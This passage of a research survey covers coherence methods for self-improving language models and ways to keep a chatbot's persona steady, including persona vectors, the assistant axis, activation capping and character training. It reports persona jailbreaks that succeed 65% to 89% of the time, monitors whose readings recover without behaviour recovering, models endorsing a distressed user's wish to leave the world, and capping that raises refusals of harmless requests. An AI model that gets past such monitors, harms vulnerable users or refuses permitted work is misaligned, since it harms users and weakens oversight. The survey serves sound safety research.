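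None of the methods dealt well with questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but all the unsupervised methods were about equally confident on both. An engineer who uses such a method because no labels exist would also lack the labels needed to notice these failures.

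### Projection onto coherent models

The rain example has a general version. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, study a narrower kind of coherence, in which a model must give the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts. They project the original model π₀ onto the set of all models that do this and call the result π̂. To measure distance, they use a Bregman divergence:

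D(p‖q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q)·(p − q), where F is a convex function.

With F(p) = ‖p‖², this is squared distance. With F as the negative entropy, it is the KL divergence. If the ideal model π* belongs to the same convex set of coherent models, they prove that

D(π*‖π̂) ≤ D(π*‖π₀) − D(π̂‖π₀),

with each divergence averaged over prompts. The projected model is therefore closer to the ideal by at least the distance it moved.

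Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, and the two wordings are equally common. The KL projection gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 under both. If "yes" is correct, the average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) falls from 0.40 to 0.29. If "no" is correct, it falls from 1.50 to 1.39. The improvement is 0.11 either way, but in the second case the wrong answer still has a probability of 0.75.

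Projection also avoids the trivial solution found by the medical model that learned to answer "Yes" to every X-ray question. That model was coherent in this sense, but it was far from the nearest coherent model. The theorem gives no guarantee for a method that stops at any coherent model it reaches.

The theorem assumes that the prompts are equivalent. If they are not, as with the two similar pneumothorax questions that have opposite answers, the ideal model lies outside the set. Mohri and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. Let ε be the ideal model's distance from the set and D̂ the distance the original model moved. With squared distance, projection still helps if ε is below D̂/4. With the KL divergence, the limit depends on the smallest probability. If no probability is below 0.01, the proof requires ε to be below D̂/40,000, which is so strict that the result has little practical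 relevance.

These theorems concern an exact projection within a convex set of models. Mixing the predictions of two neural networks does not generally give a prediction that another network of the same size can produce, so the set of real networks need not be convex. Fine-tuning on a consistency penalty may approximate the projection, but the theorems do not prove that it does.

### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

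The projection theorem doesn't explain why ICM could match training on correct labels, since removing contradictions alone gives such small gains. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose that the missing information comes from the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a whole set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1),

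which is the logarithm of their joint probability. An efficient code needs about −χ bits to write the answers down, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. Answers that follow a common pattern are short to describe because the earlier ones make the later ones predictable.

In one example, a person chooses a sauce for burgers and another for fries. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise with both, 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, and the remaining probability to other combinations. Mayonnaise with both takes 1.74 bits to describe and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.51, so mayonnaise with both is the more coherent choice. Yet when each question is considered separately, mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.35, while mayonnaise has 0.3.

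The example also shows that greater coherence can lower average accuracy, even when the model's probabilities for people's tastes are exactly right. The coherent pair has the best chance of being right on both questions, but it gets fewer answers right on average (30% instead of 35%).

Qiu and colleagues connect the two through labelled examples. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on N random labelled questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

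√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, this limit is 32 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits to describe and 15 points for answers that take 20 bits. A short description therefore gives better protection against overfitting, provided the answers also fit the labels.

The full explanation of ICM needs several more steps, which have different standings:

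| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Short descriptions limit the gap between accuracy on labelled questions and on all questions | Proved, if the order of the answers does not affect their joint probability |
| Order does not matter for language models | Assumed as an approximation, with no known limit on the error |
| Resampling each answer in light of the others eventually favours coherent sets | Proved, but the time needed may be very long |
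| The best starting model for this purpose is the one closest to the process that generates the data | Proved for a lower bound on accuracy in very unlikely bad cases |
| A pretrained language model is the closest one available | Argued from the size of its training data |
| Maximising coherence alone has the same effect as also fitting labelled answers | Conjectured, with a heuristic argument |

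Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the result about the best starting model is weaker than it sounds, because a method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than other methods in ordinary cases. They did not compare their method with other regularisers. ICM is similar but not identical to their method, because it predicts each label from all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

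The conjecture matters most for unsupervised use, where there are no labels to fit. The idea is that the pretrained model already reflects a huge number of correct answers, so searching for answers that agree with it can take the place of labels. The heuristic argument relies on two approximations that Qiu and colleagues do not prove. It also suggests that the search should not use many more unlabelled questions than the earlier training had relevant examples. With too many questions, the answers' agreement with one another can outweigh the influence of the training data.

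This account only partly answers the objection that a set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, can be coherent but false. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such beliefs conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and so have low coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their reply does not help when the training data favour a mistake.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues are small. In one, a weak model with 0.6 billion weights judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some of which were deliberately wrong but convincing. The weak model gave the wrong solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it judged them one at a time. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable related solutions became when considered together. GPT-5 had written the wrong solutions on request, so the test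 doesn't show that the method would catch mistakes a model makes by itself or deception it learns in training.

In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and also rose on problems outside that set. Early trials sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the program drew half of each revision from the original prompt. Even with this change, accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, about ten points above the last round, but identifying the best round requires the correct answers.

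## Keeping a chatbot's character steady

A coherence check compares answers to separate questions. People who talk to a chatbot for hours also expect its character to stay recognisably the same. Under the stability principle, an assistant should keep the same character through long, emotional or manipulative conversations. Researchers call this character a persona and a departure from it persona drift.

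Researchers have not agreed on what must stay the same. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines drift as a model moving progressively further from its assigned role. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, count only changes in how a model's responses read, and don't assume that it has a lasting identity. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated character the same questions about worries, emotions and motives throughout a conversation and measures how far the answers move from the first ones. The character is also vague to begin with. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training data.

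### Directions for traits and for the assistant

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues made single traits measurable with persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how the method works:

1. Prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and record its activations.
2. Prompt it to suppress the trait and record them again.
3. Average each set and subtract the second average from the first.

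The result is a direction in the space of activations. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of any activation onto this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The average with the trait has a projection of 6.4 and the average without it has 1.4, so a new activation with a projection of 2.0 looks much more like one from the model without the trait.

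*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project with several Anthropic researchers, applied the idea to whole characters. The team had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each. Another model judged which responses stayed in role, and the team averaged each character's activations over those responses. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was near the consultant end.

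Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the characters. Adding this direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, changed the model's behaviour. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

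Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues steered two models along it that had only learned to predict text, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds a working direction for "evil" in OLMo-3 7B after about 12.6 billion tokens, very early in its training.

### Monitoring a conversation

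To monitor a conversation, a program averages the activations over the tokens of each response and tracks the average's projection onto the axis. Lu and colleagues did this for 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long, with other language models playing the users. The three models' projections stayed near the assistant end of the axis during help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

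The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the word "drift", which suggests a slow slide, does not quite fit. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience pushed them away.

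Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern without looking at activations. They copied the context of real coding sessions at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and they compared these scores with scores after meaningless filler of the same length. In one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. Across 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first point tested and did not grow.

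The size and sign of the gap depend on the judge. Averaged over the 57 sessions, it was 0.17 points with the main judge but −0.12 with another. In the 23-model comparison, every model was also continuing a session that Claude had written, so part of the gap may come from style the models picked up from Claude's text.

A low projection is a moderately good warning of harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen different roles, asked it harmful questions, and found a correlation of magnitude 0.39 to 0.52 between its projection and its rate of harmful answers. Responses near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An engineer can therefore use the projection to detect that the model has left its default character, but not to identify the character that replaced it.

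### Steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model an unwanted trait. Preventative steering tries to avoid this by adding the trait's persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

Adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning can keep the weights from learning the trait. Suppose the training answers are easiest to imitate when the projection onto the trait is 2 units higher. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss falls as the weights learn to add those 2 units. If the program adds them instead, that change to the weights no longer lowers the loss. When the program stops adding the vector, the projection returns to where it started. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a common fine-tuning method can learn to add a constant vector to the activations, so training can have the same effect as steering.

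Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts newer than its training data. Learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to make things up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but increased hallucination. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector at inference also brought it back, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and the model did worse on MMLU.

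A good MMLU score does not rule out other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, which raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results at the strongest steering they tried. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, that the model fulfilled.

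| Model and trait | Trait, steered | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

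Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, and it barely affected MMLU accuracy. The change in refusals was welcome, partly because the hallucination data seem to have already damaged the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy produced only small changes, and their direction varied across safety tests.

The traits were also harder to suppress than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and used data designed to produce the trait, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer and taught the model true facts. Either difference could explain the gap. Each result in the table comes from a single run.

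### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, whether or not anything is wrong. Activation capping acts only when the projection onto the assistant axis falls below a floor τ. For an activation h and an axis v of length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

With a floor of 1.0, an activation of (2, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example as the axis, the projection is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The minimum of 0.4 − 1.0 and zero is −0.6, so the procedure adds 0.6 of the unit direction. The new activation is (2.36, −0.52), and its projection is 1.0. If the projection had been 1.3, the minimum would have been zero and the activation would not have changed. The cap thus projects the activation onto a constraint, like the velocity correction in Manek and Kolter's stable dynamics model.

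Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and their best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor near the default assistant's average projection, so the cap probably makes small changes to many ordinary responses and large changes to unusual ones.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by their scores on these tests, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

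Lu and colleagues then replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user was withdrawing from other people, and Qwen had promised, "I will be with you forever". With the cap, it still offered support but suggested contact with others. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised signs of a crisis. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the replays don't show how a real person would have responded to the different answers. They list simulated users as a limitation, and they tested no frontier models or models trained to reason before answering.

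The capability tests also did not measure coding, tool use or the refusal of harmless requests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports problems in all three areas with a different method of changing activations at inference. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and some versions of the method did worse at coding and tool use, although scores in general knowledge and mathematics barely fell.

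### Can one direction stand for a character?

Lu and colleagues say that the assumption of a single straight direction is probably flawed. Some information may have a more complicated form, and parts of the character may be in the weights without appearing in the activations. The directions they found for all 275 characters together explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest presumably comes from the content and grammar of the text.

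Other work supports treating the axis as one useful direction among several. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a direction from assistant and role-play responses, and found internal features that moved the model along it and changed its behaviour to match. It treats the direction as a measuring scale, not as the only place the assistant is located. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds a direction that predicts and steers preferences across personas, but it is not the only direction that matters.

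Single traits can be difficult to isolate. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness overlapped, so steering towards one also increased the other by a smaller amount. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) could not extract some traits with the standard method, and concludes that persona vectors are more like a map than a set of sliders. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that makes a model give in when a user disputes its answer. Candidates that looked convincing failed stricter checks, while a known control direction passed them. This result covers only one way of finding directions, in models with at most 1.5 billion weights.

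Ding and colleagues pose a more direct challenge. They steered Qwen 3 32B along the axis that Lu and colleagues had released. After part of a coding session, the model's projection had moved away from the assistant. Adding the axis back restored the projection, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. This shows that the surrogate can recover without the behaviour recovering. It does not refute capping, because the test added a vector at a single layer, at four strengths, whereas Lu and colleagues applied a cap and needed several layers.

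Once a cap is on, the projection at the capped layers can never fall below the floor, whatever the model writes. An engineer who also monitors that projection therefore needs some other measure to tell whether the cap is working.

A character can also change in ways that its position on one axis does not capture. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how a Qwen3 model represented different personas before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Afterwards, the differences between personas were concentrated in fewer directions. Shifting every persona by the same amount would have left those differences unchanged.

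### The default, good conduct and role-play

The cap protects a model's default character, good or bad, because the axis compares the default assistant with other characters and the formula includes no measure of harm. The default was a sensible standard for the three models tested, which gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the harmful questions when not jailbroken. If a model were sycophantic by default, a floor based on its own responses would tend to keep it sycophantic, much as consistency training can entrench an existing fault. Lu and colleagues accept that developers must construct a good persona as well as stabilise it.

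Steering a model towards a pleasant character does not guarantee good conduct either. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a model steered towards a prosocial persona fulfilled harmful requests at least as often as one steered towards an antisocial persona, at every steering strength tested. The paper attributes this to the prosocial direction also making the model more compliant.

Users sometimes want a model to leave its default character. A novelist may ask for a ghost's voice, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. *Many Are My Names* suggests that models use some of the same machinery to separate the assistant from role-play as they use to separate it from storytelling, so a cap could make jailbreaks less effective but also make fiction blander.

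There is little evidence on how the cap affects creative writing and role-play, which the capability tests did not include. When prompted to play a broker of inside information, the capped Qwen took the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is the desired result in this case. An engineer could switch the cap off when a user asks for fiction, but many jailbreaks are requests for fiction.

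### Training a character from a description

Instead of holding a model near its default, developers can train the default itself. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, start from about ten first-person statements that describe a character. Training then has two stages:

1. A larger model answers prompts in character, and the model in training answers them without instructions. Preference training (DPO) makes the in-character answers more probable.
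2. The model writes descriptions of itself and holds conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforces the character.

They trained three models of up to 8 billion weights on 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. One robustness test began with an answer from the original model and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier's score for recognising the intended character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. A judge model also rated the trained models' answers as more coherent than answers produced by steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

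Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the malicious character. Their results mostly fit this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell by about seven points for both benevolent characters they tested. The robustness scores are averages over all 11 characters, so a model that stays malicious or flattering counts as a success.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, put the stability principle into a reward. They trained models to play people, such as a patient with depression, because simulated patients tend to recover implausibly after a few kind words. A judge model J gives 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. For a character description P and lines r₁, …, r_T, two of their measures are:

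- Prompt-to-line consistency: the average of J(P, rₜ) over all lines.
- Line-to-line consistency: the average, from the second line on, of the lowest J(rᵢ, rₜ) over all earlier lines i.

If the third of four lines contradicts the first and no other lines conflict, lines two to four score 1, 0 and 1, so line-to-line consistency is 2/3. A third measure checks whether answers inferred from the conversation still match the description.

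Training Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on the prompt-to-line score raised that score by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. Human raters also found the new dialogues more consistent. However, people rating consistency in this study agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so there was no firm standard for the judge to match. A bland speaker who reveals nothing could also score well. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their reward may penalise justified change, since people change their minds and patients sometimes get better.

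### Steady style and steady values

Most of these measures respond to how a model talks. The coding-session test mainly detects whether a model says "I don't have preferences" or names a favourite language. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner with a reminder of about 78 tokens. Part of the reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer the judge rewards. The reminder also made models follow formatting instructions better, but an exchange of the same form that didn't mention character worked just as well.

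A model's manner can therefore change independently of what it would help a user do, so its conduct can get worse while its manner stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues state that consistency is not a proxy for ethical behaviour.

Measuring values inside the model has the same difficulty. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it becomes active for phishing. A high reading means the current character likes the task, so an engineer must already know which character is present to interpret the reading.
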